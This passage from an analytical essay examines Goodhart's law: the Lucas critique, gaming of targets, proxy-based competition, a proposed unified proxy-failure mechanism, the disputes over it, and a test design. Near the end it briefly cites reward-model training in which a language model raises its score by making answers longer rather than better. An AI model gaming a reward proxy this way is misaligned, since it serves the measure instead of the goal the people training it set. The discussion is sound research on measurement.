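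This supports the claim that causal structure matters, but a forecaster still has to find out which structure a particular proxy has. How the error depends on the goal can matter too. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what one might expect from the cases with independent errors.

A small experiment can often settle the question. A school that suspects reading scores are only a symptom could coach a few randomly chosen pupils for the test and see whether they understand an unfamiliar book better than uncoached pupils do. This makes the causal account the easiest of the three to use for forecasting, provided that people in the trial raise the proxy the same way they would under the real target.

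### People who change their behaviour

Robert Lucas explained why a relationship can change when a government relies on it, even if nobody is cheating. Economists had estimated equations for spending, investment and wages, then used them to simulate new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas pointed out that these equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A new policy gives people a reason to expect something different, so they decide differently and the old equation no longer describes them.

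One of his examples is consumer spending. According to Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a fixed share of the income they expect to last and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. Suppose the share is 90%, and half the variation in income between households is lasting and half is temporary. An economist who cannot tell the two apart will find that households with an extra £1 of income spend about 45p more.

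The government then uses this estimate of 45p to predict how much households will spend from a £1 tax cut. If households expect the cut to last, they will spend 90p of it. If they know it is a single payment, they will spend almost nothing. The estimate was accurate only for the mixture of lasting and temporary changes in the original data.

A lasting tax cut would raise spending by twice as much as the government predicted. Lucas's argument therefore gives a reason to expect the relationship to change, but no general reason to expect a worse result. It doesn't supply the fact missing from Armstrong's argument.

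The Lucas critique predicts no failure if a policy continues a pattern that people already expect. A government that kept making the same mixture of temporary and lasting changes could go on using the figure of 45p. The critique also does not apply where expectations play no part, such as in the relationship between a lorry's speed and its fuel consumption.

Lucas concluded that simulations with the existing equations could "in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of different policies. He accepted that they forecast well in the short term, but economists kept them accurate by refitting them often, largely ignoring data from before 1947, and adjusting the results after a run of errors. These adjustments help predict the next quarter under the current policy, but their success is not evidence that the equations can predict the effects of a new policy.

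His conclusion seems too strong for policies with quick effects, because he also thought people would usually adapt slowly. An equation might still predict fairly well over one year even if it was useless over ten.

The direction of the failure is easier to predict when the cause is gaming. Once an incentive makes people care about a measure, they look for the easiest way to improve it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how someone may find a cause of the measure that the original analysis left out because it had always stayed constant. Before the surgical department had a six-month limit, it gained nothing by sending patients for unnecessary reassessments, so its old records would contain no sign that reassessments could distort the figures.

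Gaming requires that people have something to gain, can influence the measure, and find doing so easier than serving the goal. Where staff cannot reset patients' recorded waiting times, treating patients sooner may be the easiest way to improve the figure, so this account predicts that the target will work. Managers can ask about these conditions beforehand, for instance by having staff who will not face the target list every way of meeting it, but they may still miss methods that someone invents later.

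People can also exploit a measure without changing what goes into it. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's measure is the goal plus an error, and someone with different aims chooses among the options before the regulator does. Suppose a ministry buys the schoolbooks that reviewers score most highly. A publisher that can guess which books the reviewers will overrate might submit only the most profitable of those. The ministry then ends up selecting for the publisher's profits, even though the reviewers are honest and the publisher never tried to influence them.

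### Competition without anyone aiming at the measure

Competition can push a whole group towards a proxy even if none of its members pursues it deliberately. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target. Choosing winners requires a ranking, which people have to produce with limited time and information. Universities, for example, cannot wait to find out whether a researcher's results will replicate, so they rely on publications. Researchers who publish more are more likely to get jobs, and they pass their methods on to their students.

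Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a population of researchers in which those who published more trained more successors. Less rigorous methods took over under most plausible conditions because careless researchers published more, even though no researcher changed methods in response to incentives. If a proxy fails this way, honest staff are not enough to protect it, and the failure may take an academic generation to appear.

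Braganza added people who care about the goal. Each person decides how hard to work, partly to serve the goal and partly to keep up with competitors. Those who fall below a threshold risk losing their place to someone who copies a winner's practices. At the highest level of competition Braganza modelled, only the top 10% were safe. Caring about the goal held back the drift towards practices that served only the proxy, but competition still limited people's ability to pursue their shared goal.

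The claim that any proxy becomes a target is almost true by definition, because Braganza defines the proxy as a summary of whatever makes competitors succeed, so competition favours those who score well on it. The claim does not imply that this competition harms the goal.

The model represents the proxy and the goal as directions with an angle between them. The cosine of the angle is the amount that one unit of work aimed purely at the proxy adds to the goal. This is half a unit at 60 degrees, zero at 90 degrees, and minus half a unit at 120 degrees. Such work therefore helps the goal whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees, which Braganza presumes is true in most cases. If so, competition would usually cause a shortfall and only in exceptional cases a reversal.

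Whoever runs the model has to choose the angle, so the model cannot supply it for a real proxy. Braganza suggests looking at how people produce the measure. Journals prefer positive results, so when careers depend on publications, researchers who report positive results will do better. Companies publish earnings every quarter, so managers are likely to neglect benefits that take years to arrive. Anyone could have made these predictions before seeing a failure, but they cover only the kind of distortion, not its size.

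### Forecasts and explanations after the event

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly relied on facts that researchers had already reported. One study found that electronics manufacturers were most likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. The model explains both patterns. Employees look after something their employer owns, such as customers' goodwill or a restaurant, and a strong incentive to sell could lead them to neglect it.

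Explaining known facts supports a mechanism less than predicting new ones does. These facts also concern which contracts firms choose, not what happens to the goal when a firm chooses badly. They are evidence that measures fail only if firms generally pick the contract that serves them best. Braganza doubts that any similar pressure corrects the incentives of a whole society.

The argument behind the Lucas critique is a better candidate for a successful forecast. In the 1960s many economists thought a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued before the end of the decade that this would stop working once people expected the inflation and demanded higher wages to match it. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries. Rising oil prices probably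 explain part of this, so it was not a clean test, but Friedman and Phelps had described the mechanism before the relationship broke down.

The Bombay government's worry about cobra breeding shows how forecasting from a mechanism can go wrong. Officials had not shown that anyone could breed cobras quickly enough to do it profitably. Such a forecast is only as reliable as its weakest step, but critics can check the steps before the predicted event.

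Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach has since produced predictions that researchers can test on new data. Their 1994 follow-up predicts that firms should be more likely to employ their own sales staff as performance costs more to measure or as work other than selling becomes more important. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) offers a statistical method for testing whether this likelihood rises consistently as those factors increase.

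An experiment would be more convincing. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) considers cashiers who have to scan goods efficiently and be pleasant to customers. Better scanner data make slow work easier to detect, which gives cashiers more reason to work fast and less reason to be pleasant. The model predicts that shops will then need to put more resources into analysing customer feedback. Researchers could test this by improving the scanner data in randomly chosen shops.

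Researchers could test whether scanning speed fails as a proxy for good service by tying cashiers' pay to it in some shops and having outsiders measure queues and customer satisfaction in all of them. If the problem is a trade-off between speed and helping customers, satisfaction should rise as queues shorten, then fall as cashiers stop helping people. If cashiers are tricking the timer, recorded speed should improve while the queues stay the same.

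## Whether there is one mechanism or several

In the cashier experiment, a trade-off and a trick with the timer would be rival explanations for poor service. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, regard both as forms of a single mechanism, which they also find in drug addiction, grade inflation and the courtship of peacocks. If they are right, a study of schools can teach us something about hospitals, and perhaps about brains. If the failures instead have unrelated causes, the evidence for Goodhart's law is several smaller bodies of evidence for different claims.

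### The case for one

John and colleagues, who work in neuroscience, economics and biology, collected about two dozen examples and asked whether the similarities between them were only superficial. They describe every case in the same four terms. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi the colonial government was the regulator, the residents were the agents, and rats' tails were the proxy.

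Neither the regulator nor the agents have to understand the process. When peahens choose mates, they are the regulators, peacocks are the agents and the tail is the proxy. In addiction, the regulator is the brain system that prioritizes possible actions, and the agents are the brain's representations of those actions. The proxy is the dopamine signal, which normally helps the brain estimate which actions are worth taking. A drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the habit of taking it, regardless of its effect on the person's health.

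The argument rests on three propositions:

1. A system that regulates in pursuit of a goal will typically use a proxy.
2. Using the proxy to reward or select agents creates a pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge.
3. They diverge when nothing counterbalances or constrains this pressure.

Proxies are hard to avoid because many goals are hard to observe. Nobody could continuously count Hanoi's rats, let alone work out how much each resident had done to reduce their number. People also cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing consistently between options requires ranking them, which implies a single scale.

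The pressure arises when results on the proxy have consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. John and colleagues think actions that serve only the proxy often take less effort than actions that serve both. People looking for the easiest way to score well will tend to find these actions, and so will blind variation and selection. Agents may also shift effort away from work that helps the goal but doesn't affect the proxy. The account covers both the cashier who tricks the timer and the cashier who stops helping customers in order to scan faster.

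These claims are weaker than Strathern's wording. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" to mean only that the proxy and the goal diverge, just as economists use "market failure" without meaning that the market has stopped working. They also list limits on the divergence. Some animal signals are so closely tied to the animal's condition that it cannot fake them. A firm with badly misleading measures may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to correct them.

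John and colleagues admit that existing formal models are specific to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. For now, they describe what the cases share only in words.

### Testing a pressure that something may cancel

If a proxy fails, one can say that the pressure on it was too strong, and if it keeps working, that something limited the pressure. John and colleagues also have a category for failures that turn out to be useful, which they call "proxy appropriation". For example, aspartame triggers the tongue's sweetness receptors so strongly that people need hardly any of it. Its sweetness therefore doesn't indicate calories, which is why dieters choose it. Together, these descriptions could fit any result.

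A pressure can be measured even when it has no visible effect. A spring balance shows how hard someone is pulling on a sledge that doesn't move. To test the claim about proxies, researchers likewise need to measure the pressure separately from the outcome.

One way to test for this pressure is to vary the size of the reward, since John and colleagues expect higher stakes to produce more pressure. An experiment could pay randomly chosen schools for their test scores while auditing all schools equally. If scores tracked learning equally well in the paid and unpaid schools, either the pressure does not exist or the constraints cancelled it completely. The second explanation would become less believable if the result kept recurring in schools with little auditing and obvious ways to cheat. John and colleagues would predict results like the rise in cheating in Chicago's low-achieving classrooms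 after 1996.

Their claim about complexity is harder to test. They suggest that the more complicated the causes in a system are, the less likely the same actions are to be best for both the proxy and the goal, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. It is also unclear how to measure complexity. A hospital is complicated, but if nobody can reset a patient's recorded wait, there may be few ways to shorten it without treating the patient sooner. Counting those ways would be more useful than rating the complexity of the whole hospital.

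John and colleagues also expect failures to be milder where the regulator faces competition, and more persistent in institutions with few such constraints. But one of their examples is Wells Fargo, an American bank with plenty of competitors, where staff under pressure from sales incentives opened accounts without customers' knowledge. They suggest that such failures may be visible in firms because the market has not yet had time to correct new tricks. That is possible, but the prediction can be tested only if someone decides beforehand how long the market should need.

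In a commentary published with the article, the ecologist Keith Harris gives a more specific account by comparing three rates in the evolution of animal signals: how fast the preference for a signal changes, how fast animals invest more in the signal, and how fast the cost of producing it falls. If preferences change fastest and the cost hardly falls, costly signals can remain reliable. If the cost falls faster than investment rises, even costly signals will eventually inflate. If preferences change slowly, inflated signals can persist. Harris offers this as a way to compare existing models, and a fuller model would still have to work out the exact conditions. But a biologist who could estimate the three rates would know what to expect before seeing the outcome, whereas nobody has worked out a similar comparison for hospital targets.

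### What the commentators disputed

Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, argues that two of the ecological examples are not failures. In one, peahens prefer large, bright tails even though such tails make peacocks less healthy. If the peahen's goal is healthy offspring, the tail is a misleading proxy. Nonacs replies that her evolutionary success depends on how many grandchildren she has. The tail is a good guide to that, because a showy son may have many offspring while a healthy son with a dull tail may never find a mate.

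The other example is a race between newborn marsupials. Some mothers have more young than teats, and one observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for quality, and argue that an infant with unusually strong forearms can beat a healthier rival. Nonacs answers that an infant gains nothing from winning a teat if it dies before breeding. He expects selection to balance arm strength against general health in the way that gives the infant the best chance of becoming a mother. That balance would also suit the infant's own mother.

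The second reply seems too hasty, because although a mother is equally related to all her young, each infant is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. An infant may therefore benefit from putting more resources into its forearms than would be best for its mother. The biologist Robert Trivers made this argument about parents and offspring in general in 1974. Neither side gives figures for how well strong-armed infants survive, so the example is weak evidence either way.

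Nonacs suggests warning colours as a better case. Many harmless species have the bright colours of poisonous ones, so the colours can be a very inaccurate guide to danger. Predators still avoid brightly coloured prey, because attacking a poisonous animal can harm them far more than missing a meal. A proxy can therefore remain useful despite widespread cheating, depending on how much harm mistakes do and who suffers it.

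Bruce Burns, a psychologist, compares proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples of it. This rule can go wrong, as when heavy media coverage makes a rare event seem common, but it does not get worse with use. Burns points out that memory has no aim of its own that conflicts with judging frequency correctly. In Hanoi, by contrast, residents cared more about a steady income than about having fewer rats. He concludes that the solution may be to bring the agents' goals closer to the regulator's rather than to look for a better proxy.

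A conflict of aims seems essential when people game a measure. But it seems irrelevant in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, where careless methods spread even though no researcher changed methods to gain anything. This is some evidence that the two failures have different mechanisms.

Other commentators found the unification convincing. Browning and Veit (2024) apply it to their own field in *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure*. Animal welfare researchers wanted their subject to look scientific, so they relied on measures of stress such as heart rate and hormone levels. For a long time they paid little attention to whether animals had good experiences. Browning and Veit think a few well-chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could partly overcome the problem.

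Their example shows that stress was an incomplete measure of welfare. It does not show that the link between stress and welfare weakened because people relied on it, which is what the mechanism predicts. Jakob Kapeller and colleagues insist on this distinction, accepting the mechanism for citation counts but arguing that many proxies are bad from the start. Scientific publishers have profit margins of 20–40%, partly because they don't pay researchers to write or review papers. Profit is therefore a poor measure of what publishers contribute to society, whether or not anything has made it worse.

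The philosopher Tuomas Pernu asks who decides what counts as a failure. An addict's dopamine system may be working as it should while the addict's life falls apart. John and colleagues agree that a claim of failure is always relative to a particular regulator's goal. This is reasonable, but it means researchers who count failures have to fix the goal before they look at the results. Otherwise they could turn the peacock's tail from a failure into a success by changing the goal from healthy offspring to grandchildren.

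Two of the most famous cases also fit the scheme badly, although John and colleagues list both. Between 1971 and 1973 the Bank of England did not reward or select commercial banks according to M3, so the feedback that the mechanism requires was missing. In Lucas's example of the tax cut, households are not pursuing a proxy. Both cases resemble the rat case much more loosely, in that a past relationship stopped holding after a change in policy.

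### The case for several

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, divided Goodhart's law into four kinds and illustrated them with the correlation between height and skill at basketball. He and Manheim set out the four kinds more formally in their 2018 paper. This report adds the remedies in the table.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Basketball example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
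| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for error | A very tall person picked at random plays worse than the best players, who are shorter | Measure skill more accurately |
| Extremal | The correlation fails outside the familiar range | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Stay within the range that people have checked |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | Someone practises basketball in order to grow taller | Act on something that affects the goal |
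| Adversarial | Other people respond to the measure for their own ends | Players lie about their height | Measure the players yourself |

John and colleagues try to fit all four kinds of Goodhart's law into their single mechanism. They describe the regressional and extremal kinds as mistakes of inference, and the causal and adversarial kinds as problems that arise when someone changes the world. They argue that a mistaken inference also affects the world once someone acts on it. They treat the adversarial kind as a special case of the causal one.

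This explanation fits regressional Goodhart less well. A university that admits the applicants with the highest test scores selects partly for luck, but choosing them does not change the test. Next year's scores will reflect ability and luck in the same proportions as before, so the selection has not made them a worse proxy for ability.

The result would be different if successful applicants taught their methods to the next year's applicants. Some of those methods might raise scores without improving ability, and if they spread, the test would become a worse guide to ability. The single mechanism therefore seems to apply when people or processes use a proxy repeatedly and each round affects the next, but not when they choose once among existing options.

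The four kinds are not four mechanisms either. "Extremal" describes where a proxy fails but not why. A proxy could fail at extreme values because resources have run out, as they did for the surgical department, or, as with height, because extreme values often result from a disorder that also weakens the body. The adversarial kind can include the others, since a publisher who knows which books reviewers overrate is exploiting the reviewers' errors. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on how finely one divides them.

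Anyone choosing a measure will find it more useful to ask which changes would prevent a failure. If the university kept its questions secret, applicants could not memorise the answers, but they would still make lucky guesses. If it asked four times as many questions, errors from independent guesses would halve relative to the maximum score, but applicants who had bought all the answers would still get full marks. The university could not learn how to deal with luck from an experiment showing that secrecy works against cheats. In this practical sense, gaming and selection on error have different mechanisms.

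Secrecy also has a drawback. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, points out that clear criteria make it easier for candidates to cheat but harder for evaluators to make corrupt choices. A university that hid its criteria to reduce cheating might therefore make corruption easier.

### A real law or a shared name

Goodhart's law could be a genuine law even if measures fail for many reasons. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the general argument in *Special Sciences* (1974), using Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. When people must accept debased coins at the same value as sound ones, they spend the debased coins and keep the others. Economists can have laws about money even though metal, paper and entries in a bank's records have no interesting physical property in common, because what matters is how people use it. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning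 that physically different things can play the same role.

Jaegwon Kim raised a difficulty for this argument in 1992. Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade. If someone tests a thousand pieces of jade and all happen to be jadeite, the results are no evidence about nephrite. Kim thought the same could be true of other categories whose members are alike only at a higher level. Fodor replied in 1997 that jade was a misleading comparison, but he admitted that he could not explain why sciences other than physics find laws at all.

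Goodhart's law would resemble Gresham's law if measures failed because of a feature common to otherwise different cases, such as an easy way to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. If the cases shared only the outcome, it would be more like a claim about jade, which is two different minerals. The familiar examples don't help decide between these possibilities, because people chose them for having ended in failure.

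Whether Goodhart's law has one mechanism or several affects how much evidence bears on a given case. Suppose that of twenty documented failures, twelve involved gaming, five involved trade-offs and three involved selection on error. If one mechanism underlies them all, a hospital considering a new target can learn from all twenty. If the mechanisms are separate, a hospital worried about gaming has only twelve relevant cases, and another hundred studies of selection on error, such as studies of test-takers who scored well by luck, would not help.

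### A test that could separate them

Researchers could test whether there is one mechanism or several by checking whether a rule learned from one set of measures predicts failures in another. They would start with perhaps 100 measures that schools had used as targets, including the successful ones. Some researchers would first decide what each measure's purpose was and what counted as failure. Other people, who did not know the results, would then judge whether each measure offered an easy way to improve the figure without serving that purpose.

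Suppose 50 of the school measures were easy to game and 60% of these failed, compared with 20% of the other 50. The researchers would then sort 100 hospital measures by the same rule. If ease of gaming matters in hospitals as it does in schools, the measures that are easy to game should again fail much more often. If about 40% failed in both groups, the rule would not help predict failure in hospitals. With 50 measures in each group, a gap of more than about 20 percentage points would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The gap matters more than the overall failure rate, which might differ between schools and hospitals.

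Success in hospitals would show that evidence from one field can apply to another, but most cases in both fields might be gaming. To test whether the law holds across different mechanisms, the researchers would have to apply the rule where nobody is trying to exploit the measure. Reward models for training language models are one option, since in an experiment researchers can choose the goal and measure it exactly. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, training can raise the score by making answers longer rather than better. Animal signals would be a harder test, because biologists would first have to agree on the goal.

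The researchers should also make forecasts from separate rules for gaming, trade-offs and selection on error, and compare them with the single rule's forecasts. If the single rule did about as well, even among cases with different causes, Goodhart's law would be a real regularity in Fodor's sense. If only the separate rules worked, "Goodhart's law" would be a shared name for several laws. If the single rule worked in schools and hospitals but failed for reward models and animal signals, that would support a law about how people respond to incentives, and researchers would need other evidence before expecting the same of algorithms or animals.
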